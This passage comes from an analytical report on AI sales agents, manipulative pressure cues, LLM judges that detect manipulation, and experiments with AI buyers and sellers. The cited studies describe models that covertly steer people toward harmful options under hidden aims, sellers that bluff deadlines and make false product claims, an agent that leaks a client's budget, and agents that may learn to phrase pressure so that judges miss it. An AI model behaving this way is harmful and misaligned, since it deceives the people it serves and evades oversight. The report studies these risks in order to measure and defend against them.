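The lists mostly agree about the pressure versions and disagree about the advocacy versions. A list that counts scarcity claims as manipulative only when they are false would flag neither an agent that truthfully tells a buyer about limited slots she needs nor one that truthfully mentions them to hurry a buyer who doesn't need them. A list without that requirement flags the second agent, but usually flags the first as well.

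How much a false positive matters depends on the action it triggers. Cuvin and colleagues warn a shopping agent about social proof and tell it to choose some other item. A broadband company that truthfully reported a high renewal rate would therefore lose the sale for doing so, and the buyer might end up with a worse contract.

None of these lists has a cue for Repetition or Persistence. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven persuasion strategies, including scarcity and repetition, by having one language model try to talk another out of a known fact. When the models chose their own approach, they mostly repeated themselves and had little success, but they were more persuasive when explicitly instructed to use repetition as a strategy. Every claim in these tests was false and every listener was a language model, so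 the results can't show how repetition affects a human buyer hearing true claims. Ju and colleagues also don't claim that their strategies are manipulative in themselves.

A longer list of cues might still miss persistence. DeepMind's judge marks responses for cues, and its main score is the share of responses that contain at least one, so eight polite follow-ups could each pass.

### The DeepMind experiments

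Akbulut and colleagues wanted to know both how often a model uses these cues and whether people change their minds or spend money as a result. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each study dealt with public policy, finance or health. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three groups:

- The first group read cards that presented one side of the question more favourably.
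- The second group chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- The third group chatted with a model that had the same kind of goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative cues.

The model in the second group most resembles a seller agent that must close the sale honestly, although a seller agent's goal is usually obvious. The instruction doesn't guarantee that everything the model wrote was true. Because the cards were also one-sided, the experiments measured what a conversation added to one-sided reading, not the total effect of advocacy.

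Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. Akbulut and colleagues counted how many people changed sides. They also counted how many of those who were neutral or already leaned towards the model's position moved at least half the remaining distance to full agreement.

Each study also involved money. In the policy studies, participants could give up some of a small bonus ($3 in the US) to support a campaign group that shared their final view. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake an extra bonus on that division. In the health studies, they could give up part of their bonus for a few days' trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, as participants learned afterwards.

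The percentages below come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
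| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The effects on belief were largest in finance and smaller but still clear in policy. In health, the model told not to deceive did no better than the cards and strengthened fewer people's views, while the model told to use cues changed more people's minds than either.

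Finance was the only area where the effect on money was larger than chance would easily explain. Even that result is weak evidence about selling, because participants staked the bonus on their own division of the funds, and talking to the model may have made them more confident in whatever they had chosen. The supplement trial is much more like a purchase, and neither model sold noticeably more trials than the cards did.

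AI agents may still be able to sell supplements. The cards in the health studies were written as reviews from a focus group, and they were more persuasive than the cards in the other two domains. The model may also have been unusually dull. Participants who talked to the non-deceiving model about health rated it 4.25 out of 5 for repetitiveness, compared with 3.22 in policy, and found it less helpful. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on health topics kept it close to its script. Results in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

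### Cues and success

The judge examined only the policy conversations, because the researchers had validated it only for that subject. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the model told to use cues, and in 8.8% from the model told not to deceive. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering, and appeals to guilt. There are no comparable rates for the finance and health conversations, which were closer to selling.

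When Akbulut and colleagues had the model talk to simulated participants, the shares rose to 64.5% and 22.3%, but fell to 1.9% when they asked the model to help the person decide instead of arguing for one side. Giving a model a side to argue for may therefore be enough to produce many more cues, even when nobody asks it to manipulate. This is relevant to seller agents, though the model clearly behaved differently with simulated participants than with real ones.

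In the policy studies, the model told to use manipulative cues produced more than three times as many responses containing them as the other model, but the two models' effects on beliefs, petition signing and donations did not differ significantly. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move toward the model's position, while those whose conversations included othering or doubt about their environment were more likely to change their beliefs.

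These last findings are exploratory. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of relationships they tested, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The direction of causation is also uncertain. A model might appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting, which would link guilt with failure even if the appeals helped a little. The comparison between the two models is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned participants to them.

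Shen and colleagues tested the same question using other researchers' detection methods. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, and in some of the conversations the model pursued a hidden aim. They measured how much each person's belief changed, then had GPT-4o score every conversation with the detection methods. The scores' correlations with the size of the belief change were near zero, between −0.05 and 0.04, except for a general rating of persuasiveness, which reached 0.14. Shen and colleagues note that this doesn't make the methods bad at recognising manipulative language, which is their intended purpose.

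Belief change would be an incomplete test of pressure, because a buyer may sign just to stop the messages without changing her mind about the contract. Even a detector that predicted belief change perfectly would miss this kind of pressure.

### How accurate the judge is

To validate their judge, Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 human annotations of 499 model responses from 271 conversations. One of the judge's two test sets contained clear examples labelled by academics who study manipulation and related subjects. On these examples, the judge gave the right answer 94.8% of the time, found 93.8% of the cues that were present, and was right in 92.8% of the cases it flagged.

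The second set was deliberately hard. It contained only responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so many were borderline and none were obviously innocent. Measured against two human readers' labels, the judge was right 57.3% of the time, and 69.9% of its flags were correct.

Truthful pressure probably resembles the second set more than the first. The clear examples presumably include messages that no honest seller would send, but many honest sellers use the sentence found in both versions of Scarcity.

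The human labels were not very reliable either. Experts examined a small number of the hard cases, and agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.046 between experts and lay readers. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge applies a more stable, if conservative, definition of the cues than lay readers do. That may be true, but 0.15 is still poor agreement, and it is doubtful that the hard cases had a settled answer for the judge to get right.

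Shen and colleagues found somewhat better agreement on PUPPET's tactics. Two trained readers chose the same tactic for 55% of 98 messages (alpha 0.47). They agreed much more about how strongly the model was pursuing a hidden aim (alpha 0.80), although they rated only 17 conversations. The AI judge recognised hidden aims less readily than people did. On a five-point scale, people gave an average rating of 4.54 to conversations with a hidden aim and 1.42 to those without, while the judge gave 2.17 and 1.17.

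Cuvin and colleagues tested how well four models detect dark patterns on web pages. The models identified the pattern at some point in 63% to 73% of tasks, but their accuracy at individual steps ranged from 32% for GPT-4o to 71% for GPT-5. Neither measure shows how often the models would flag a page with no dark pattern. For a company that wants to keep selling, that false-alarm rate matters at least as much as how many patterns the models find.

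All these tests used particular models and instructions, and newer models may do better. But a better model can't resolve the ambiguity in a cue called "false urgency" whose definition doesn't mention falsehood.

### False alarms when pressure is rare

Suppose a company has 1,000 sales transcripts, 50 of which contain objectionable pressure. Its judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It therefore raises

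0.9 × 50 = 45 correct alarms and 0.1 × 950 = 95 false ones.

Fewer than a third of the 140 alarms are correct, even though the judge seems accurate. Innocent transcripts outnumber manipulative ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. For most alarms to be correct, the judge would have to flag fewer than 4.7% of the innocent transcripts while still catching 90% of the manipulative ones.

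When DeepMind's judge flagged a cue, it was right 92.8% of the time, partly because cues were so common in the set it judged. If the published figures pool all eight cues, they imply that about 39% of the items contained the cue in question and that the judge wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the others. With the same error rates and only 50 cases in 1,000 items, it would raise about 47 correct alarms and 44 false ones, so only slightly more than half of its flags would be correct, even with clear examples.

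The calculation treats each transcript as a single item. If a judge instead examines ten replies separately, wrongly flags 4.6% of innocent ones and makes its errors independently, it will flag at least one reply in about 38% of innocent conversations. Real errors probably cluster, because a company's agent tends to reuse the same sentences. This can make the problem worse, since one true sentence about installation slots could be flagged in every conversation where it appears.

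False alarms are especially harmful if the company uses the judge's flags to train its agent. An agent that loses reward for every flag could learn to stop mentioning real deadlines. It might also learn to apply the same pressure in words the judge doesn't flag.

A chat interface could also show the buyer the judge's labels during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026) built one that names and explains PUPPET's tactics as they appear. They tested it on 488 people seeking advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the labels moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those who did not.

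This is a large effect, and it suggests that buyers could use such warnings. But every participant was talking to a model that was working against them, so the experiment can't show how labels affect honest sellers. Smith and colleagues caution that badly calibrated warnings may make people too sceptical of AI information in general. If two in three warnings were wrong, as in the example of 1,000 transcripts, buyers might reasonably start ignoring them or stop believing honest sellers.

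### What a judge would need besides the words

Klenk argues that wording alone cannot reveal manipulation, because two speakers can choose the same sentence, one to reveal reasons and the other only because it works. If he is right, no improvement to the model would remove all of the judge's errors.

Suppose 1,000 customers hear that three installation slots are left, and 50 of them don't need one. A judge that sees only that sentence can't treat the two groups differently. If it flags every case, it catches all 50 but wrongly flags the other 950. If it flags half at random, it catches about 25 and wrongly flags about 475. Either way, only 5% of its flags are correct, which is no better than chance.

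A judge that reads the whole conversation can do better, because it may see that the customer wrote that any time next month would suit her, or that the agent brought up the slots just after she hesitated. Klenk could fairly reply that this shows her needs, not the agent's reasons for speaking. But under the mistake account, an auditor only has to know whether the shortage mattered to her.

Some of the missing information is in the company's records. For Scarcity, the judge could use stock data to confirm that three slots were left and to check whether the shortage reflected demand or the company had only ever opened three. To tell whether this buyer needed a slot, the judge would also need her order history or something she had said earlier, perhaps in a different chat.

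For Deadline and Final offer, the judge would need the pricing rules and the reason for them. A supplier's notice that its tariff closes on the 31st supports the agent's account of the deadline, but a rule that starts a 20-minute clock whenever a customer mentions a competitor suggests a different purpose. Neither would normally appear in the transcript.

Judging persistence requires a single log of earlier refusals across email, phone and chat, since an agent could send two messages through each and look restrained in all three. An ordinary program can count refusals more reliably than a language model can. The model would then only need to decide whether each follow-up contained anything new, which is a narrower question than whether it was manipulative. Repetition is the easiest of the six to judge, because the transcript contains both the buyer's question about the cancellation fee and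 the agent's failure to answer it.

Better records could also reduce the false alarms in the earlier example. Suppose a second judge reads the 140 flagged transcripts along with the relevant records, and it too catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. About 41 correct alarms and 10 false ones would remain, but the two judges together would miss about 10 of the 50 real cases instead of 5. This calculation assumes that the second judge's mistakes are independent of the first's, which is more plausible if the second judge has evidence the first lacked than if the same model rereads the same text.

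More information about a person doesn't always help a model predict how persuasion will affect them. Shen and colleagues asked four models to predict how far each participant's belief would move, first from the conversation alone and then with the person's demographic details and personality scores added. The predictions improved noticeably for one model and hardly changed for the other three. How outgoing a customer is probably matters less than whether she can wait until next month.

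Collecting such records is risky because a seller agent with access to them could learn the same things as the judge, such as that a customer gives in late in the evening. A company could show the history only to the judge, but an agent often needs some of it to serve the customer properly.

Records help least with social proof. They can confirm that 71% of similar households renewed, and that those households are similar, but they can't show whether the agent cited the figure as evidence or to make refusing feel odd, unless it revealed this with a remark like "you'd be the only one on your street". To find out, an auditor would have to rerun the agent with a figure that is poor evidence, such as one from a very different kind of household, and see whether the agent still cites it.

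## What experiments with sales and negotiation agents have found

Rerunning an agent with altered facts can help show why it applies pressure, but not how much that pressure changes what people buy. Experiments with AI sellers and AI buyers come closer to measuring that effect, though most either mix pressure with lying or leave it unclear whether a deadline or shortage was real.

### Haggling over second-hand goods

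In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over 20 goods and rentals from a collection of Craigslist negotiations, at prices between $50 and $5,000. The seller had instructions to get the highest price it could, for a 10% commission on the profit. The buyer had a target price and, in most versions, instructions to express an emotion. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 each played both roles, which made nine pairings.

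An evolutionary algorithm searched for the emotions that got the buyer the best deals. Each candidate strategy included a table of probabilities for moving between seven states, such as from sadness to anger. Before each of the buyer's messages, the program drew the next state and told the buyer to feel it. A strategy that ended in a deal scored in proportion to

savings ÷ (1 + log of the number of rounds),

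and one that ended without a deal scored nothing. The program kept the best strategies, recombined and randomly altered the others, and repeated this for up to five generations.

In all nine pairings, buyers with evolved strategies saved more than buyers with one fixed emotion or none. In a separate test of training length, average savings rose from 11.4% after one generation to 41.7% after five, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 90% to 100%. Long and colleagues define savings in two different ways, so it is unclear whether the 41.7% is a share of the asking price or of the seller's margin.

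These gains went to buyers, but some sellers used high-pressure tactics. One warned that its price would rise if the buyer didn't commit within five rounds, and another reserved a good price for "immediate decision-makers". Some also made false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. Long and colleagues don't count how often sellers used these tactics. They say that sellers learned them through the optimisation, but their algorithm changed only the buyer's strategy. It is more likely, as they also suggest, that language models were trained on a great deal of sales talk and reproduce it when told to get a high price. If so, a company's sales agent could use high-pressure tactics without being trained to.

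The threat to raise the price was also empty, because the sellers' instructions forbade them to go above their previous offer. The offer to buyers who decided immediately might have been real, but nothing in the set-up required the seller to withdraw it. The experiment therefore shows that models readily talk as though an offer is about to expire, but it doesn't show what happens when an offer really does expire.

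The buyers weren't honest either. One got a chandelier down from $120 to $100, below its own $108 target, after saying it would have to skip meals that month. The transcript closest to truthful pressure involves a house listed for rent at $4,000, when the buyer's target was $2,800. The seller kept calling its price firm and asking whether the buyer was ready to proceed. The buyer eventually agreed to the full $4,000 "just to get this over with". That looks like the pressure version of Persistence, although the seller had permission to negotiate, so "firm" may have been a bluff.

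### Hidden aims and psychological tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 233 people on either financial or emotional decisions. Each person considered three imaginary scenarios, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant. One assistant tried to help, a second secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same with a list of psychological tactics to draw on.

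| Change after the conversation | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the table, but the difference between the assistants is large either way.

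The tactics seem to have added almost nothing to the effect of the hidden aim. However, the third assistant used urgency in only 3.0% of its replies about financial decisions, so this result doesn't show that urgency is ineffective. The assistant relied much more on pleasing the person (29.8%) and diverting attention (23.1%), and it made up information in 3.9%. The tactics may also have had some effect that the table doesn't show. In financial decisions, ratings of the hidden option differed from the helpful group's by 0.68 standard deviations with the tactics and 0.48 without.

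Both manipulative assistants also posed as helpers, whereas a seller agent's general aim is usually obvious. A better comparison for this report would replace the helpful assistant with a sales agent that is open about its aim and makes an honest case. With about 40 people in each group and no real purchases, the experiment is mainly evidence that people trust an assistant that is working against them. Nearly four in five of those who faced the tactics in financial decisions still called the assistant helpful. However, 29% of them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim.

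### Clicks and sales in the field

Field data on real purchases would avoid the problem of imaginary ones. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026), a review of phone notifications written by language models, describes a shopping system that chose whether to appeal to urgency, value, social proof or novelty for each customer. The system reportedly raised clicks by 12.5% and purchases by 8.3%.

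Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven E-Commerce Marketing Content Optimization*, compared AI-written product marketing copy with copy from templates. They compared the copy as a whole, so the result can't show what urgency or social proof contributed. They also don't report how many people took part or whether claims about stock were true.

Even the overall gain is uncertain, and the figures deserve very little weight. The abstract gives them as 12.5% and 8.3%, but the conclusion gives 10.4% and 4.1%, and the results for three types of product imply that purchases rose by 37 to 40%. Yang and colleagues also support their claim that messages such as "Only 10 Left" increase sales by citing a paper about classifying rock structures in images from oil wells.

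A smaller result from the food delivery company DoorDash is easier to interpret. According to Agrawal, the company changed only the message, not the recommended item, and got 1.8% more engagement when the message fitted the customer's situation. Tailoring a message this way resembles advocacy more than pressure. Agrawal also reports that Instagram got a higher click rate from fewer, more varied notifications, which suggests that repeating messages can reduce the attention they get. Both results come from company blogs, and neither shows whether people were glad they responded.

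### Whether honest argument sells as well

Some of this evidence suggests that a seller agent could stop using pressure without losing much. In the DeepMind study, the model told not to deceive changed views on policy about as well as the one told to use manipulative cues. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, an agent given both a hidden aim and the tactics had little more effect than one given only the hidden aim. But neither study compared honest argument with honest pressure, because a model that avoids deception may still press people.

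Both experiments also mainly measured what people believed or preferred, which leaves out sales won without changing the buyer's mind. The commercial figures for Javo involve real customers, but they only compare results with and without the agent, so they can't show which of its messages worked or why.

### AI buyers in AI shops

Sellers may increasingly deal with software that shops for someone else. Cuvin and colleagues gave AI agents 600 tasks on artificial websites. Each task contained a dark pattern that the agent could avoid. They also had 200 people attempt tasks from the same collection. The table shows how often three kinds of dark pattern worked.

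| Pattern | AI agents, lowest to highest | People |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency or scarcity | 50–88% | 23% |
| Social proof | 60–94% | 18% |
| Obstruction | 86–100% | 44% |

The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. One of the websites displayed a pop-up saying "Item Soon Gone Forever!" about an air fryer. The air fryer didn't exist, so the claim was neither true nor false, and the experiment measures how agents react to the words. They might react the same way whether or not a shop is honest.

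*A Cue's Hidden Price* puts a price on such reactions. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. The extra price at that point measures the sentence's influence:

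price-equivalent = the smallest premium at which the model chooses the product no more than 50% of the time.

The full audit covered 113,472 trials and seven language models. Each product carried the added sentence equally often and appeared first equally often, because models tend to favour the first option they see. At equal prices, six conditions looked equally strong, with models choosing the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time. The sentence's monetary value in those conditions ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price, or from $1.60 to $21.40 for a $100 pair of headphones.

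One comparison described one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which means the same thing. Models would pay one of the largest premiums for the first wording. This is good evidence that true sentences can influence an AI buyer without giving it new information. At equal prices, the scarcity message won more often than the "9 out of 10" wording did, but models would pay a smaller premium for it, so it may work partly by breaking ties.

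Buecheler and colleagues point out that this kind of influence can be rational, since a claim that 10,000 customers chose a product carries some information. To identify mistakes, an experimenter needs tasks with a right answer. In some of the tests in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), only one product matched the requested budget, colour or brand. An experimenter could test pressure by putting a scarcity message on a product that doesn't match and seeing whether the agent buys it anyway.

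Other results are less favourable to sellers. In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight promotional devices on four AI models. Only product ratings consistently worked much as they do on people. Scarcity messages and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or even negative effects. According to Global Retail Alliance, the models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, and they chose from a realistic grid of products. The grid may explain part of the disagreement, because a scarcity message has more influence when two products are otherwise identical than when prices and ratings also differ. Different models may also respond differently.

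### Pressure on a buyer that doesn't tire

An AI buyer loses almost nothing by refusing eight messages, so it has no reason to buy just to stop them. Persistence might still work, because a model's replies are partly random and each message is another chance of a yes. A developer can prevent this by programming the agent to end the conversation after one refusal. The AI buyer that took the house "to get this over with" gained nothing by ending the negotiation sooner. The model was probably imitating what a weary person would say, but its owner would still have paid the extra $1,200.

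An exploding offer can work even on a buyer that never tires. In the earlier example, an offer was worth 60 to the buyer and a rival's deal was equally likely to be worth 100 or 0. Suppose an AI buyer can check the rival for free. If the first offer lapses in the meantime, searching is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the agent should still take the 60. Speed may protect an agent that can compare every tariff in 30 seconds from a 20-minute limit, but a seller agent could shorten the limit to ten seconds.

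The AI buyer also has to decide whether the deadline is real. If the offer will in fact stay open, free searching is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. Let *p* be the probability that the deadline is real. Ignoring it is then worth

50*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 30*p*,

compared with 60 for signing at once. The agent should ignore any deadline that is less than two-thirds likely to be real. A seller with a record of telling the truth can therefore hurry even a perfectly rational machine.

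More reasoning may not help an AI buyer resist dark patterns. When Cuvin and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) to 16,384, the dark patterns' success rate rose from 38% to 71%. With little reasoning, the model treated the air fryer pop-up as ordinary marketing. With more, it considered whether the pop-up was a sign that the product was worthwhile, and chose that product. If that is typical, the message worked by influencing the model's reasoning, whereas time pressure is expected to work on people by bypassing theirs.

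The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, though. With little reasoning, the model completed the task in only 16% of attempts, so in at least 46% it neither completed the task nor triggered the pattern. Many of those attempts may have gone wrong before the pattern could affect them. If no attempt counted as both a success and a failure to resist, then among attempts with either outcome, the model failed to resist 70% of the time with little reasoning and 73% with a lot, which removes most of the apparent effect.

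When a second model pointed out dark patterns, urgency worked less than a fifth as often as before, and social proof less than half as often. This is a large improvement for a buyer's agent, but such warnings can also count against honest sellers.

### Training an AI buyer to be loyal

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, define a loyal agent as one that keeps private any information the other side could exploit and bases its decisions on evidence authorised by the person it represents. They generated cases in which the correct decision followed from authorised evidence, then added manipulative material such as invented endorsements and urgency. Without special training, GPT-5.5 sometimes changed its financial recommendations in response, although it had information about how much cash the client needed to keep available.

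To train smaller models, they used the reward

R = −1 + 1.5D + 0.5F,

where D is 1 for the correct decision and 0 otherwise, and F measures how well authorised evidence supports the model's stated reasons, from 0 to 1. A correct decision with fully supported reasons earns 1, while a correct decision with unsupported reasons earns 0.5. Wrong decisions earn at most −0.5, however well supported their reasons are.

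Training raised the share of correct decisions from 54% to 66% for Qwen3-4B, from 59% to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 52% to 80% for Marin 8B. Claude Opus 4.8 got 88% right without the training. Qwen3-4B did better when instructed to reason about loyalty (73%) than when trained. The published results don't separate scarcity or urgency from the other kinds of manipulation, so it is unclear how much training improved resistance to either.

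The method also doesn't distinguish pressure based on true claims from pressure based on false ones. Huang and colleagues built their cases so that the added material never contained useful information, and they judge a decision by whether it rests on authorised evidence. By this standard, a loyal agent should ignore a real deadline that it learns about only from the seller. In the example above, that would leave its owner worse off by an average of 10 compared with signing at once. The owner could avoid the loss by authorising a source the agent can check, such as written offer terms or a retailer's stock records.

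Protecting private information may be more useful against truthful pressure, because any seller agent, honest or not, can better target offers that expire quickly when it knows what a buyer would pay. In one of the negotiations, GPT-5.5 disclosed a renter's budget and lease requirements. Llama 3.1 8B's leakage score fell from 37% to 6% after training. The score weights each disclosure by how much damage it could do. The model also became slightly better at its tasks, so the score didn't fall simply because the model stopped communicating.

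### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares truthful pressure with truthful advocacy for the same product. Simulated customers would be a poor way to test this. Buecheler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 31,865 real shopping sessions on which the best model working from prompts alone predicted the customer's next action only 11.86% of the time. The models also tended to buy more than the real customers did.

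A broadband company could run the experiment with people who are actually looking for a contract. It would randomly assign them to one of two versions of a seller agent, both offering the same tariff and giving the same information about it. To test social proof, both versions would cite the 71% renewal rate, one as evidence of quality and the other to make refusing feel odd. To test scarcity, both would mention the three installation slots to customers who don't need one soon, one in an opening list of facts and the other when the customer hesitates. Testing one tactic at a time would show which ones matter.

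An experiment on deadlines can't give both groups identical facts, because the deadline is one of the facts. Both groups could still be offered the same £28 price, while one has until the end of the month to accept and the other has 20 minutes. The company would have to refuse the discount to anyone who came back late, and an independent auditor would have to check that it did, because otherwise the experiment would be testing another bluff.

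A comparison of an advocate agent with one that applies pressure would need to count cancellations as well as sales. Suppose 1,000 people talk to each agent. The advocate makes 200 sales, of which buyers cancel 20, and the agent that applies pressure makes 260, of which buyers cancel 70. Pressure leads to 60 more sales and 50 more cancellations, so the company keeps only 10 extra contracts. The comparison should include everyone who talked to each agent, because pressure also changes who becomes a buyer. Looking only at buyers would mix up people who regret a hurried choice with people who would never have signed after an ordinary conversation.

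To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cancellations from 10% to 15% of sales, the experiment would need about 680 buyers in each group. If one person in five bought, each tactic tested would require about 3,400 people per group. A company whose agent talks to thousands of people a day could manage this in a week or two, but few university laboratories could.

Cancellation rates will also miss people who regret signing but never get round to cancelling. Researchers could ask all buyers a month later whether they would sign again, and offer a random half of them one-click cancellation. If many more people in that half cancel, a low cancellation rate was partly due to inertia. Researchers should also ask people who refused to sign how much the conversation bothered them.

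Some participants would end up with contracts they don't want, so the researchers should release them at the end of the study. They couldn't announce this beforehand, because a deadline puts much less pressure on people who know they can withdraw freely. An ethics committee would have to decide whether the findings justify leaving participants with an unwanted broadband contract for a month.
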